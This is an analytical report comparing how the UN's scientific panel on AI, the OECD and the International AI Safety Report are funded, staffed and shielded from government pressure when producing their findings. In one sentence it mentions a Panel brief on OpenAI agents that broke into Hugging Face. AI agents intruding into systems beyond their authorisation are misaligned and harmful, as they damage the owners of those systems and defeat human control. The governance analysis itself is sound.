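The Panel has no guaranteed share of the UN's dues. Paragraph 10 of its founding resolution requires the Secretary-General to arrange support "within existing resources and mandates", a phrase diplomats use when they want new work without a new budget line. Instead, the Panel gets the time of people the UN and its agencies already employ.

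When Guterres presented his list of experts in February 2026, Sherwin Bryce-Pease of South African Broadcasting read the paragraph aloud and asked how a system with no money would support the Panel. According to *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres replied that he was sure he would find funds for a purpose of such global interest. He also expected members to pay their dues and change the financial rules. Asked why he thought the United States would pay, he said that dues were an obligation, not a matter of confidence.

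He proved partly right, since members changed the rule in June and the United States paid some of its debt in September. But neither step gave the Panel a budget.

In practice, "existing resources" means people already employed across the UN system. The July report (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) lists 21 secretariat staff. Nine, including Amandeep Gill, work for the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and the other 12 come from elsewhere in the UN system, including the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN human rights office. Some of the organizations lending staff have money troubles of their own. The human rights office gets about 60% of its funding from voluntary contributions, and the United States decided in July 2025 to leave UNESCO. A manager at either might recall someone to fill an empty post, without meaning to harm the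 Panel.

One advantage of this arrangement is that the Panel has no separate line in the regular budget for opponents to cut. The Assembly's budget committee normally works by consensus, so a separate line would give a hostile government a chance to bargain over it every year.

### The Panel's donors

In its July report, the secretariat thanks the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund for "financial and in-kind contributions" (in-kind means staff, premises or services instead of cash). The Omidyar Network is a philanthropic organization started by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam. The secretariat says the Panel could not have done its work without these donors. If so, existing resources were not enough even for the first four months. Two of the staff work on fundraising and logistics.

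The United States has never contributed to the Panel, so a hostile administration in Washington has no donation to withdraw. The IPCC, which also relies on voluntary contributions, has already lost its American money. The three governments that could now hurt the Panel's finances fastest are friendly to it. A new coalition in Berlin or a tight budget in Tokyo could affect its funding more than American opposition at the UN.

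The secretariat does not say how much each funder contributed. Tucker and colleagues complain that readers also cannot tell cash from in-kind help. A government that lent one official for a month would appear in the acknowledgements the same way as one that paid for most of the year's travel. Tucker and colleagues also find it awkward that three high-income governments and a fund built on technology wealth support a body that warns about the concentration of AI in rich countries and large firms.

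That second point matters more for the Panel's credibility among developing countries than for its political insulation. The acknowledgements omit the amounts given, which matter for both. If Germany gave 90% of the cash, the Panel would in effect have one sponsor, but if the four donors gave similar sums, it could probably survive the loss of any one of them. The acknowledgements also don't mention conditions. A grant towards the cost of meetings leaves the scientists free to choose their subjects, but a grant for a brief on, say, AI in health gives the donor some influence over what they study next, even if the scientists carefully guard the brief's contents.

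### The OECD's core budget and its other money

The OECD's funding is more secure. Under Article 20 of its Convention, the Council sets the scale for dividing the organization's general expenses and can finance other spending however it chooses. In practice, the money comes in three forms.

All OECD members pay towards the core budget, Part I. They share some of the bill equally and divide the rest according to the size of their economies. Part II budgets cover programmes that interest only some members or that have their own membership, such as the PISA tests of 15-year-olds. The participants pay for these under separate arrangements. Governments, the European Union and foundations also make voluntary contributions, often for a named project.

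The United States is the largest contributor to Part I of the OECD's budget. Its share has been a little under a fifth in recent years, well below its share of the members' combined economic output. OECD dues pay directly for the analysts and committee staff who do the work, so they benefit the OECD more than UN dues benefit the Panel.

The OECD has less protection than the UN against a member that will not pay. Its Convention has no equivalent of Article 19 of the UN Charter, so a member in arrears does not automatically lose its vote. At least on the text of the Convention, a government could withhold its dues and still block decisions on how the OECD spends other members' money.

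The Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* explains that Congress has typically paid the UN through two accounts. One of these, for contributions to international organizations, has traditionally covered American dues to the OECD too, so a deep cut to it would affect both organizations in the same year. Governments that spread AI work across the UN and the OECD to protect it should not treat their funding as fully separate.

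The most important funding distinction in the OECD's AI work is between core staff and projects with outside funding. Core staff typically maintain the AI Principles and prepare committee meetings. The incident monitor and the reporting framework for companies are the kind of project that attracts donors, since each has a visible product. The Global Partnership on AI brought a different funding tradition to the OECD, because its expert centres in Montreal and Paris had relied heavily on Canadian and French public money before the merger. The OECD's overall accounts cannot show how much a given AI project depends on outside funding, since the organization could get most of its income from dues and still run a monitor on a single grant.

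A simple formula shows why the breakdown by project matters. Let *c* be the part of a project's money that comes from the core budget, *s* the largest member's share of that budget, and *v* the share of the project's voluntary money that the same member gives. If that member stops paying and the OECD spreads the loss evenly, the project loses

*c* × *s* + (1 − *c*) × *v*

of its income. Take *s* as 20%. A project that lives entirely on the core budget loses 20%. If half its money is voluntary and all of that half comes from the same member, it loses 60%. If the voluntary half comes entirely from others, it loses only 10%. Outside money can therefore protect an AI project from Washington as well as expose it, and the effect depends on who the donor is.

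### What Britain pays for

The Safety Report has no members to charge dues. Britain provides its secretariat through the AI Security Institute, and staff at Mila have worked alongside the British officials. Mila receives substantial funding from the governments of Canada and Quebec, so some Canadian public money probably reaches the project indirectly. Most of the scientists have other employers and the project runs no laboratory, so its costs should be mainly for organizing, editing, travel and publication.

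Britain has promised to support the International AI Safety Report until it has a permanent home, and has set no end date. Parliament approves money for government departments each year, although ministers plan spending several years ahead. A minister looking for savings would see a small expense that benefits many other countries, few of which would agree to share the cost.

However, Britain has kept the International AI Safety Report going since 2023, while the UN, whose 193 members are legally obliged to pay, came within weeks of running out of cash. One willing funder can be more dependable than a large group with one unwilling member, provided that funder stays willing.

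### How much income each body would lose

How badly a hostile government could hurt a body by cutting its funding depends on the share of the body's income it provides. If the largest payer provides a share *s* and stops paying, the remaining payers would have to raise their contributions by a fraction *s* / (1 − *s*) to fill the gap. If nobody fills it, and the body spends evenly through the year and has no reserves, it lacks money for 12 × *s* months of the year.

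For the UN's regular budget, *s* is 22%, or about $759 million of the $3.45 billion. The other members would have to pay 28% more (0.22 / 0.78) to cover that share, or the UN would have nothing to spend for about two and a half months. The table shows the same calculation for the other cases. The OECD figure is rounded, and the last three rows are hypothetical because the real shares of the Panel's four donors are unknown.

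| Case | Share of income lost | Increase the others must pay | Months without money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN regular budget, without the United States | 22% | 28% | 2.6 |
| OECD core budget, without the United States | About 20% | 25% | 2.4 |
| A body with one host government | 100% | Nobody left to pay | 12 |
| Hypothetical: four donors giving 25% each | 25% | 33% | 3 |
| Hypothetical: four donors giving 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% | 40% | 67% | 4.8 |
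| Hypothetical: one donor giving 70%, three giving 10% each | 70% | 233% | 8.4 |

A body funded by only four donors would get at least a quarter of its money from the largest, so it would depend more on that donor than the UN's regular budget depends on the United States. The Panel's position is somewhat better because UN agencies also lend it staff, though they could withdraw them.

The United States and China together owe 42% of the UN's regular budget, enough for five months of spending. In July 2026, when both were behind on their payments, the controller expected the money to run out four months before the end of the year. That is close to the five-month shortfall that would result if neither country paid, but the match is partly luck, because China had paid part of its bill by then and dozens of smaller members had paid nothing.

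The Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons offers a clearer case, because the United States stayed a member but did not pay in full. By October 2026 the United States had paid 20% of its €17 million contribution for the year. In November the organization was missing a quarter of its $91 million budget and had used up an €8 million reserve, according to The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). Its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told staff that operational activities would stop in December while managers revised the plans for 2027. If this can happen to a body with a treaty, inspectors and newly discovered chemical weapons in Syria to destroy, a scientific panel on AI can hardly expect to be treated better.

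The table doesn't show how likely each payer is to stop paying. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that Britain has a 5% chance of dropping the Safety Report in a given year and the United States has a 50% chance of withholding its 22% share of UN dues. The expected loss is then 5% of income for the Safety Report (0.05 × 100%) and 11% for the UN (0.5 × 22%), which makes the body with one sponsor look safer. But a small project cannot survive losing all its income, whereas the UN can get through a bad year by cutting posts. For a body that has to publish every year, the worst case should count for more than the average.

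For the Panel, this comparison lacks each donor's amount, the split between cash and in-kind help, and the value of the staff on loan. For the OECD, it lacks the share of each AI project that depends on voluntary money and the names of the donors. For the Safety Report, it lacks only what Britain spends in a year and what Mila adds. These sums are probably not large by government standards, and publishing the Panel's would do more to settle the argument about donor influence than another statement of its independence.

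### Pooled funds, long pledges, endowments and foundations

Tucker and colleagues want governments to pay for the Panel through pooled or ring-fenced contributions. In a pooled fund, donors pay into a common account and cannot tell which report their money funded. Ring-fencing reserves the money for the Panel so that the UN cannot use it to cover a shortfall elsewhere, a protection that looks valuable after the summer of 2026.

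But a pool does not stop the largest donor from leaving. It also gives new power to whoever manages the account and decides what to pay for first. If UN officials manage it, the Panel depends more on the office that already coordinates its staff. If the donors sit on a committee, they regain some of the influence they gave up by pooling their money. Capping each donor's share would help more. With a 20% cap, the Panel would need at least five donors, and if one left, the others could replace its share by paying at most 25% more.

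Ring-fenced money does not protect a program if the organization around it cannot function. The chemical weapons body planned to pause some activities that donors partly paid for, such as training and deployments to Syria. A full account for the Panel would not help much if the UN could no longer pay the people who run it.

Multi-year pledges would give governments fewer chances to change their minds. A pledge that ran past February 2029, when the present members' terms end, would cover the Panel's most exposed period. But a pledge is weaker than a legal obligation, and the American arrears show that even legal obligations can go unpaid. In July 2025 the US Congress went further and used the Rescissions Act to take back money it had already approved for some UN-related accounts. Donors who want to protect the Panel from their successors should pay in advance instead of promising. They should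 also avoid commitments that all expire together, which would replace an annual risk with a larger one every few years.

An endowment removes the yearly funding decision, because the body invests a large sum and lives on the returns. If it can safely spend 4% a year, it needs 25 times its annual budget, so a secretariat that cost $4 million a year (an invented figure) would need $100 million. Japan pledged $100 million to the founding endowment of the UN University, whose staff help to edit the Panel's reports and which takes nothing from the UN's regular budget. An endowed Panel would depend on financial markets and on the trustees who invest the money. Governments would also lose their usual way of correcting it if it drifted from its task. Few governments are likely to give such a young panel 25 years' money at once, and they would have some reason to wait.

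Foundations can decide quickly and do not face elections, so they are useful for starting a project or covering a gap when a government withdraws. But their boards also change priorities, and nobody outside can vote them out. A good part of the philanthropic money in AI comes from people who made their fortunes in technology, so a body that replaced governments with foundations could exchange political dependence for dependence on the industry it assesses. The circle of funders is also small. Tech Policy Press, which published the criticism by Tucker and colleagues, discloses that it has itself received Omidyar grants. A foundation based in the United States is also still subject to American tax law and to the administration that enforces it. Foundation money seems safest as a minority share of a body's budget, with a published limit.

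A second host would probably help the Safety Report most. Canada, for example, could agree to pay half the cost and to run the secretariat alone for a year if Britain left. That would cut the largest payer's share from 100% to 50% and give the scientists time to find another sponsor. The two hosts would have to agree on budgets and staff, so a dispute between them could delay an edition, but that risk would be reasonable to accept because one minister can now end the project.

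## Who appoints the scientists and staffs the secretariats

A government that cannot close a body or cut off its money may still be able to replace the scientists who sign its findings or the officials who organize its work. The three bodies differ greatly in how they choose both groups.

### From 2,600 applicants to 40 Panel members

Guterres opened applications for the Panel on 25 September 2025 and closed them on 31 October. Anyone could apply for the unpaid three-year posts by submitting a CV and an online form in English. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* asked for outstanding expertise in AI or a related field, and promised a list that balanced disciplines, regions and genders. It excluded UN employees and allowed no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and about one in 65 succeeded.

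Governments could also nominate candidates. The Secretary-General had to give these nominations "due consideration", but nobody had to accept them. The wording reads like a compromise. According to CFR, developing countries had wanted governments to play a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence.

Three UN bodies reviewed the applications and Guterres drew up the list of nominees, whom the General Assembly appointed by 117 votes to 2. The panel has 19 women and 21 men, and only China, Germany and the United States have two members each. The members then elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs, without a vote by governments.

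Governments elect the chair of the IPCC, and in 2002 the United States used that process to help replace the atmospheric scientist Robert Watson. The oil company ExxonMobil had sent the White House a memo asking whether the government could have him replaced. The Bush administration backed an Indian candidate, Rajendra Pachauri, who won. The United States had only one vote and needed the support of other countries, but many developing countries also preferred Pachauri. The administration gained little from the change, because the next IPCC assessment, in 2007, was firmer than the last about human responsibility for warming.

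### Two objections to the list

Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* reported that Ukraine objected to the expert Russia had nominated because of a possible conflict of interest. The only Russian on the list is Andrei Neznamov. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, he is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled Russian bank, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Other members also have official roles. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office, and Qinghua Lu is a research director at CSIRO, the Australian government's science agency. A ban on such ties would have excluded some well-informed people from the Panel, though Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, had an obvious reason to scrutinize the Russian expert most closely.

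Ukraine objected to one of the candidates but could not vote against him alone, because the Assembly voted on all 40 names together. It abstained; the alternatives were to accept him or to vote against the other 39 as well. Voting on a single list protects scientists whom a government wants to punish, but it also shields weak candidates from fair criticism.

The American complaint that the selection was not transparent is partly right. The UN published its criteria, the number of applicants and the result. In its account, the UN does not explain how the reviewers ranked people, which members governments had nominated or how much a nomination counted. A public shortlist might embarrass those who missed out and expose some applicants to pressure at home. But the UN could publish how many of the 40 members were nominated by governments without naming anyone. The selection would look much more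 political if that number were 35 than if it were five.

Neither the open call nor the Panel's public account of its rules describes a way for a government to remove a member before the terms end in February 2029. Governments have more influence over members' employers. Eight of the 40 members have posts at American universities, though only two of them count as Americans under the nationality limit. Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance, Investment* describes Ressa, who teaches at Columbia, as a citizen of both the Philippines and the United States, but the UN lists her as Filipino. In 2025 the Trump administration suspended or cancelled research grants at Columbia and at Princeton, where two other members work, in disputes unrelated to the Panel. A government that wanted a scientist to resign could threaten an employer's funding in the same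 way without mentioning the UN. There is no public sign that anyone has tried this. The Chinese and Russian governments have at least as much influence over the members who live and work in their countries.

### The Panel's secretariat

The secretariat's staff come mainly from Amandeep Gill's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies; the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which sets technical standards for telecoms; and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, the staff provide logistics, administration and any substantive help the scientists request.

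Member states had not wanted to leave this job to Gill's office alone, partly because UN agencies compete for work on AI. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator who wrote the CFR analysis, says agencies lobby governments for wider mandates at one another's expense and offer advice based on self-serving readings of the rules. He adds that shrinking donations make the rivalry worse.

A mixed secretariat makes it harder for one office to steer the Panel, but each agency brings its own connections. In July 2026 the ITU was also convening the AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, and President Paul Kagame of Rwanda. Common Dreams, citing Axios, reported that Amazon's chief executive is a member. The commission is separate from the Panel, but the ITU now runs it with AI industry leaders while lending staff to the Panel, which assesses that industry.

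Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat because Gill's office has its own policy aims. Some evidence suggests that the office has not imposed them. In October 2026, Gill told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that growing inequality was the greatest risk from AI and that debates about when each risk will arrive can become pointless (Balasyan 2026, *Я не думаю, что ИИ способен уничтожить человечество сам по себе*, "I don't think AI is capable of destroying humanity by itself"). The Panel's first report instead stressed frontier AI and catastrophic risk. If Gill's office had set the priorities, the report would probably have stressed inequality more than those topics.

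### What a new Secretary-General could change

Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, after ten years. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, argue in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the choice of his successor is critical. From January 2027 the new Secretary-General can appoint a different technology envoy, move the UN's own staff to other work and decide how much effort to put into raising money for the Panel. The ITU and UNESCO have their own elected heads, so the Secretary-General has less control over the people they lend.

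The next Secretary-General cannot dismiss the 40 experts or rewrite their mandate, but will have a lot of influence over who replaces them. If the General Assembly keeps the present procedure, he or she will draw up the list of candidates for February 2029.

The United States has much more say in choosing that person than it had over the Panel's appointment in February, when it could not keep any scientist off the list. Under Article 97 of the UN Charter, the Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the recommendation of the Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France each have a veto. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other 14 members of the Council supported him. Washington can therefore block a candidate who promises to champion the Panel.

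A permanent member's veto can only block a candidate for Secretary-General. China and Russia could veto one who promised Washington a weaker Panel, and Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids the Secretary-General to take instructions from any government. But wanting a second term may influence a Secretary-General more than either the veto or Article 100. Anyone seeking a second term from 2032 will need all five permanent members not to object, and will choose the Panel's scientists about three years before that.

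### The Safety Report's chair, advisers and writers

The selection for the Safety Report was much simpler, because the British government chose the chair, Bengio, directly. He recruits the writers, mostly from universities and research institutes, and advisers nominated by governments comment on the work. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition.

A hostile government outside Britain can withdraw its own adviser or send a more difficult one, but it has no say over the writers. The writers are better protected than the Panel's members because no assembly of states votes on the writers' appointment.

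Britain is again the exception, because most of the secretariat's staff are officials of its AI Security Institute, and the government can move them to other work. The government could also ask someone else to chair a third edition. Replacing Bengio would make it harder to keep other scientists and governments involved, since his reputation is a large part of why they take part, and some of the writers might leave with him. A less famous successor would have to rely on the project's rules, which protect it less well than Bengio's reputation does.

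### The OECD's permanent staff

Permanent officials write most of the OECD's reports, so hiring matters more there than the choice of outside experts. The Council appoints the Secretary-General for five years. In practice, a senior ambassador asks each member in confidence which candidates it prefers, and candidates with little support drop out until the members agree on one. The last open race had ten candidates. One was Christopher Liddell, a White House official nominated by the first Trump administration, who withdrew in January 2021 as that administration ended. Mathias Cormann, a former Australian finance minister, won and took office that June.

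The OECD's Secretary-General appoints its staff, and Article 11 of the OECD Convention forbids them to seek or accept instructions from any government. They can challenge a dismissal before the organization's tribunal. A government that wanted to replace the AI team would therefore have to work through the Secretary-General, who also needs the other members' goodwill. Waiting might work better, because many OECD staff have fixed-term contracts, and a manager who wants to calm an unhappy member government can let a contract expire without giving a political reason.

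Member governments also lend officials to the OECD, usually while continuing to pay them. These secondees bring knowledge of their ministries. But they expect to return to an employer who will decide their next promotion, and their government can decline to send a replacement. A recall might end a project staffed by three secondees and one permanent analyst, though the project would survive fairly easily if only one of the four were a secondee.

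The OECD's expert groups also include people from universities, business, trade unions and civil society, and governments nominate some of them. The groups advise the staff but do not run the projects, so a government would gain only limited influence by packing a group with loyal experts. The co-chairs of the group on AI futures have included Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Francesca Rossi, who works for IBM.

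### Panel members with company posts

Scientists who are independent of governments may still depend on companies, which employ much of the world's AI talent. Guterres promised at his February press conference, according to the UN transcript, that the Panel's members would be "independent of any government, company, or institution". Four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms: Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse at Microsoft, Maximilian Nickel at Meta and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. According to CFR, governments disagreed about how much to protect the Panel from their own influence, but widely agreed that it needed protection from big technology companies. Oweke doubts that they achieved that protection, and notes that some of the four firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own employees.

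More than four members have commercial interests, including Neznamov at Sberbank and several founders, such as Román Orús of the quantum and AI company Multiverse Computing. None of the 40 lists a post at OpenAI or Anthropic. When the Panel wrote its brief on the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, at least three of its members worked for OpenAI's competitors. Such a member might judge a rival too harshly, or understate a danger that their own employer's products share.

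Barral's public remarks show how hard it is to judge these ties from outside. On 21 September 2026, the day the Panel released that brief, she appeared with both co-chairs in New York. A reporter asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said that AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Barral replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. A research engineer who left Barral's own company in July had given a similar warning, so she had a professional reason to play down such warnings. But Ressa and Bengio, who work for none of these firms, also called for calmer language, so her answer may just have been her scientific opinion.

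*Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, recommended a stricter design, with a committee of 15 to 20 technical experts who had no direct ties to industry or government. This rule would have excluded all four company researchers, which would have reduced companies' influence but also lost some first-hand knowledge of how they build advanced models. Under the same proposal, a council of 40 member states would have approved the experts, giving governments a second chance to object to individuals.

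A more serious accusation came on 25 September 2026, when the British outlet Byline Times published an investigation titled *UN Acknowledges ‘Conflicts’ of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026). It alleged that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. No second outlet appears to have confirmed the ties or the UN's reply, so the allegation should not carry much weight yet. Without more detail, the word "conflicts" also doesn't show whether the rules failed. They worked if a member declared an interest and stayed out of the relevant decision, but not if the member hid it.

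### Who declares interests, and to whom

The Panel's members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, but its first report does not list those interests. Governments left the detailed rules to the Panel's leaders, who are its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs. At the IPCC, by contrast, member governments decide the conflict-of-interest policy.

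Tucker and colleagues compare how three older bodies handle experts' declarations of interests. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, puts each declaration in a searchable database. The World Health Organization (WHO) discloses experts' interests before meetings and reports. A standing committee at the IPCC reviews the declarations in confidence.

The IPCC (2024) policy covers the elected leadership, the main authors, the review editors and the professional staff of the technical units that support them. Central secretariat staff instead follow the ethics rules of the two UN bodies that employ them. The Panel's borrowed staff probably also follow their employers' rules, but they have more employers and so more sets of rules. The Panel is not unusually slow, since the IPCC adopted its policy only in 2011, 23 years after its foundation and following an outside review.

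If the Panel wanted Barral to help write a brief on Google's models, the European agency's system would let anyone look up her declared interests before reading it. Under the WHO's approach, readers would learn of them at the time of the meeting or report. Under the IPCC's, a committee would judge whether they were acceptable, and readers would have to trust its judgement.

Tucker and colleagues favour full public declarations and a standing committee that can make members withdraw from particular subjects. A hostile government can search a public database for reasons to attack a scientist, but undeclared interests do more damage when a journalist finds them. If the Panel chose the committee's members from outside its own ranks, it could enforce the rules without giving any government a new way to remove people.

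### Whether the Panel and the Safety Report are separate safeguards

Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the Panel and is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI. People from his institute, Mila, contributed to the Safety Report and, according to Mila, to the Panel's first report. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares definitions of AI and shows that the Panel's reflects earlier wording from the OECD and the EU. Salvaggio objects that the Panel's version no longer mentions the humans who design the systems.

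When two safety systems share a weakness, engineers call it a common cause of failure, and it can matter more than the quality of either system. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each body has a 10% chance of losing its credibility in a given year. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both lose it is 1% (0.1 × 0.1). If half of each body's risk comes from events that would hit both at once, such as a scandal involving Bengio, that chance rises to just over 5%.

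The legal and financial risks are mostly separate, since the Assembly cannot close the British secretariat and a British minister cannot close the Panel. Having two bodies therefore protects against those risks. It gives less protection against an attack on Bengio or an error in his judgement, and agreement between the two reports does not amount to two independent confirmations.

The Panel would probably cope better than the Safety Report if he left, because it has a second co-chair and the members who elected him could presumably elect someone else. The Safety Report would have to wait for Britain to find a chair whom the other governments respected. A different chair for the third edition would make the two projects more independent of each other, but the Safety Report would lose the person who has done most to persuade governments to take it seriously.

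## Who can change the findings before publication

A government that has failed to keep a scientist off a panel can still try to soften what that scientist writes. It might ask for a weaker verb, object to a chart or delay a paper until interest has faded. Outsiders rarely see the earlier draft, so they are less likely to notice such changes than a dismissal. How politically insulated the work is depends on whether a government can require a change or only request one.

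### The Safety Report's chair has the last word

Under rules the UK government published in February 2024, Bengio decides the scope of the Safety Report, chooses its writers and settles its wording. The writers draft the text from existing research. Advisers nominated by governments must meet at least twice for each report, in meetings chaired by Bengio, to comment on drafts. The secretariat collects their comments and coordinates the edits. Bengio and the secretariat try to get the advisers to agree, and Bengio decides if the advisers still disagree.

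The advisers then see a near-final version, and anyone who disagrees can have the objection printed in a footnote or an appendix. The interim report carried one such note, from an adviser who feared its language would make humanity's outlook seem bleak no matter what anyone did. A government can therefore add its disagreement but cannot remove someone else's finding. A printed objection also has a downside for the objector, because readers can compare it with the evidence.

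The UK government said the IPCC's practice helped inspire these rules, but it left out the IPCC's requirement that governments approve the summary. The chair and the advisers agreed to the rules, and the January 2025 edition followed them, according to the UK government (2025).

Many advisers to the *International AI Safety Report* are academics, but some are government officials. The July 2025 list includes Abby Warren, a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce, and Chris Johnson, chief scientific adviser at the British department that runs the AI Security Institute. The United States still had a named adviser nearly six months after Trump took office, although it later declined to endorse the 2026 edition.

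British officials could influence the wording less visibly through the secretariat, which sorts the advisers' comments and advises Bengio on making the report suitable for policymakers. An official who presented one objection as urgent and another as minor could affect the text without overruling anyone. There is no public evidence that this has happened, and Bengio could refuse the edits. But under the rules, the process has to be open only as far as governments' confidentiality and security classification allow, so a dispute over sensitive evidence might never become public.

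### The Panel has no outside approval and few written rules

The UN says that the findings of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI are not subject to UN review or approval. In its July 2026 report, the Panel states that its members had full discretion over the content. Three people from the UN University helped with editing and drafting, but they answer to the Panel on substance and to the university only on administrative matters. Panel members are legally UN "experts on mission" and have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government.

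These protections bar certain parties from interfering, but the founding resolution sets no rules for how members should draft, review or settle disagreements. According to CFR, an assembly of all member states adopts such rules at the IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart, while the Panel's leaders must write their own. A government would have no official procedure for getting a sentence changed, and a member who suspected colleagues of giving in to a government would have none for challenging them.

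Ressa and Bengio presented the report on 1 July. According to the United Nations' software-generated transcript, Ressa said the members wrote it in about a month and a half. She said forty scientists from different backgrounds moved towards the centre, and the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. She called the result "the minimum we all agree on". The National also reported that the members were deliberately cautious and required broad scientific consensus before including a finding.

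The report's disclaimer describes a lower standard than Ressa did, "broad consensus" with no member expected to endorse every point. She may have been speaking imprecisely, or only about the main conclusions, but the difference affects how well the Panel is insulated from political pressure. A government with influence over one member can keep a sentence out if all 40 must agree, but would need influence over many if broad agreement is enough. The Panel could clarify this by publishing its threshold for agreement before its first comprehensive report, which the United Nations (2026) expects in 2027.

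### How OECD committees clear a paper

Member governments have more control over OECD papers. Staff or outside experts write a draft, and national officials comment on it, usually in a working party. For most AI policy papers, the Digital Policy Committee then has to approve the text and "declassify" it, the OECD's term for making public a document that only delegates could read. The committee often does this by written procedure, in which delegates receive the draft with a deadline and the OECD can publish it if nobody objects in time.

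When a government objects, the draft goes back to the staff, who can rewrite the passage, persuade the government or give up on the paper. Because the committee works by consensus, one member can put more pressure on an OECD paper than any government can on the Safety Report or the Panel. It can also do so without the public knowing, since the published paper usually names the committee and gives the date of approval but doesn't list the changes delegates requested.

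Some OECD work does not go through this clearance. Many working papers appear under their authors' names, with a notice that the opinions are not those of the OECD or its members, although committees clear some of these too. The Secretary-General can publish other reports on his own responsibility. No committee approves each entry in the incident monitor, and companies that use the reporting framework write their own answers. Member governments can still complain about any of this, and managers know that those governments approve their next budget. Working papers give their authors more freedom but carry less authority, since an unhappy government can dismiss them as their authors' opinion.

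### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The IPCC gives governments a formal role in approving its conclusions. Its 195 member governments first agree on the outline of a report. Scientists write the chapters and revise them after two reviews, the first by outside experts and the second by experts and governments. The scientists also write a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then meet with them for a week or more to go through the summary sentence by sentence.

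A delegate who dislikes a sentence proposes another, and the authors check whether the chapters support the new wording. Difficult passages go to smaller groups, which negotiate and bring back a new version. The meeting moves on once nobody objects. Governments also accept the full report, but they do not negotiate its wording.

The main benefit of having governments agree to every sentence of the summary is that they will find it harder to dispute the science later. In Madrid in 1995, after long arguments with delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, governments agreed that the balance of evidence suggested a "discernible" human influence on the climate. Two years before the Kyoto negotiations, oil exporters had accepted in writing a finding they would have preferred to avoid. Delegates' questions can also make a summary clearer by showing which sentences a non-specialist will misread.

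The authors can reject unsupported wording, which makes it difficult for governments to insert false claims but does much less to stop them from deleting accurate ones. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation in the IPCC's 2014 report, complained afterwards that governments had removed almost three quarters of the summary's text on that subject. He wrote that they cut whatever made any one government uncomfortable, including nearly all the examples. The full chapter remained intact, but far fewer people read the chapters than the summary.

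Agreement among the IPCC's 195 governments takes so long because any of them may object to a sentence. Suppose each government independently has a 2% chance of objecting to a given sentence. The chance that none objects is 0.98^195, or about 2%. For the Panel's 40 members, at the same invented rate, it is 0.98^40, or about 45%. Governments often act in blocs, so the real chance of no objection is higher, but nearly every important sentence in an IPCC summary will need some negotiation.

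The IPCC cycle takes six to seven years, according to CFR, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicized. At that pace, an AI assessment begun at ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would appear between late 2028 and late 2029. An annual report could use a shorter version of the procedure, but governments would then have less time to agree and a stronger incentive to delete whatever they could not settle.

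Bengio gave this as a reason for the Panel's design. When an AFP reporter compared the Panel with the IPCC, Bengio said that mixing truth with preferences distorts it, and mentioned the political wrangling over the IPCC's summary. People who had seen that process had advised the Panel to keep the science separate from policy. The separation stops governments from changing the text, but they can still ignore it.

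### Does taking part make governments accept a report?

The governments that negotiated the Panel's terms disagreed about this trade-off. According to CFR, the bloc of developing countries wanted a larger part in nominating experts and a limited way for governments to guide the Panel on administration and governance. Richer countries strongly opposed both.

Both sides had a reasonable theory of how a report gains acceptance. Governments that help choose the questions are more likely to get answers they can use, and their officials will already know the report when it comes out. This matters most to countries with few AI experts of their own. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) drew a related lesson from climate change, that a shared scientific understanding is an important first step towards collective action. But governments may not trust a report that other governments can alter. In February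 2026, Britain told the General Assembly that trust in the Panel's independence was essential if governments were to use its reports widely, according to Digital Watch.

The disagreement is about why governments reject reports. Including governments in the process should help if they reject reports because they had no part in them, but if they dislike the conclusions or the organization, it mainly gives them another way to object.

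The recent American record supports the second explanation, because the United States objected or withheld its support under three different procedures. It had no right to approve the Panel's findings, and it opposed the Panel. It had an adviser on the Safety Report, with the right to comment and print a dissent, but declined to back the 2026 edition. It had a say over each line of the summary of the UN's environment report, and it objected to most of the summary. The American delegate Lauren Lovelace told the Assembly that "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate" (Euronews, 2026), an objection that no drafting rule could have met.

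A government can approve a text and later distance itself from it. In October 2018 the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait joined the consensus on the summary of an IPCC report about 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the climate talks in Katowice, the four governments refused to let the conference "welcome" that report.

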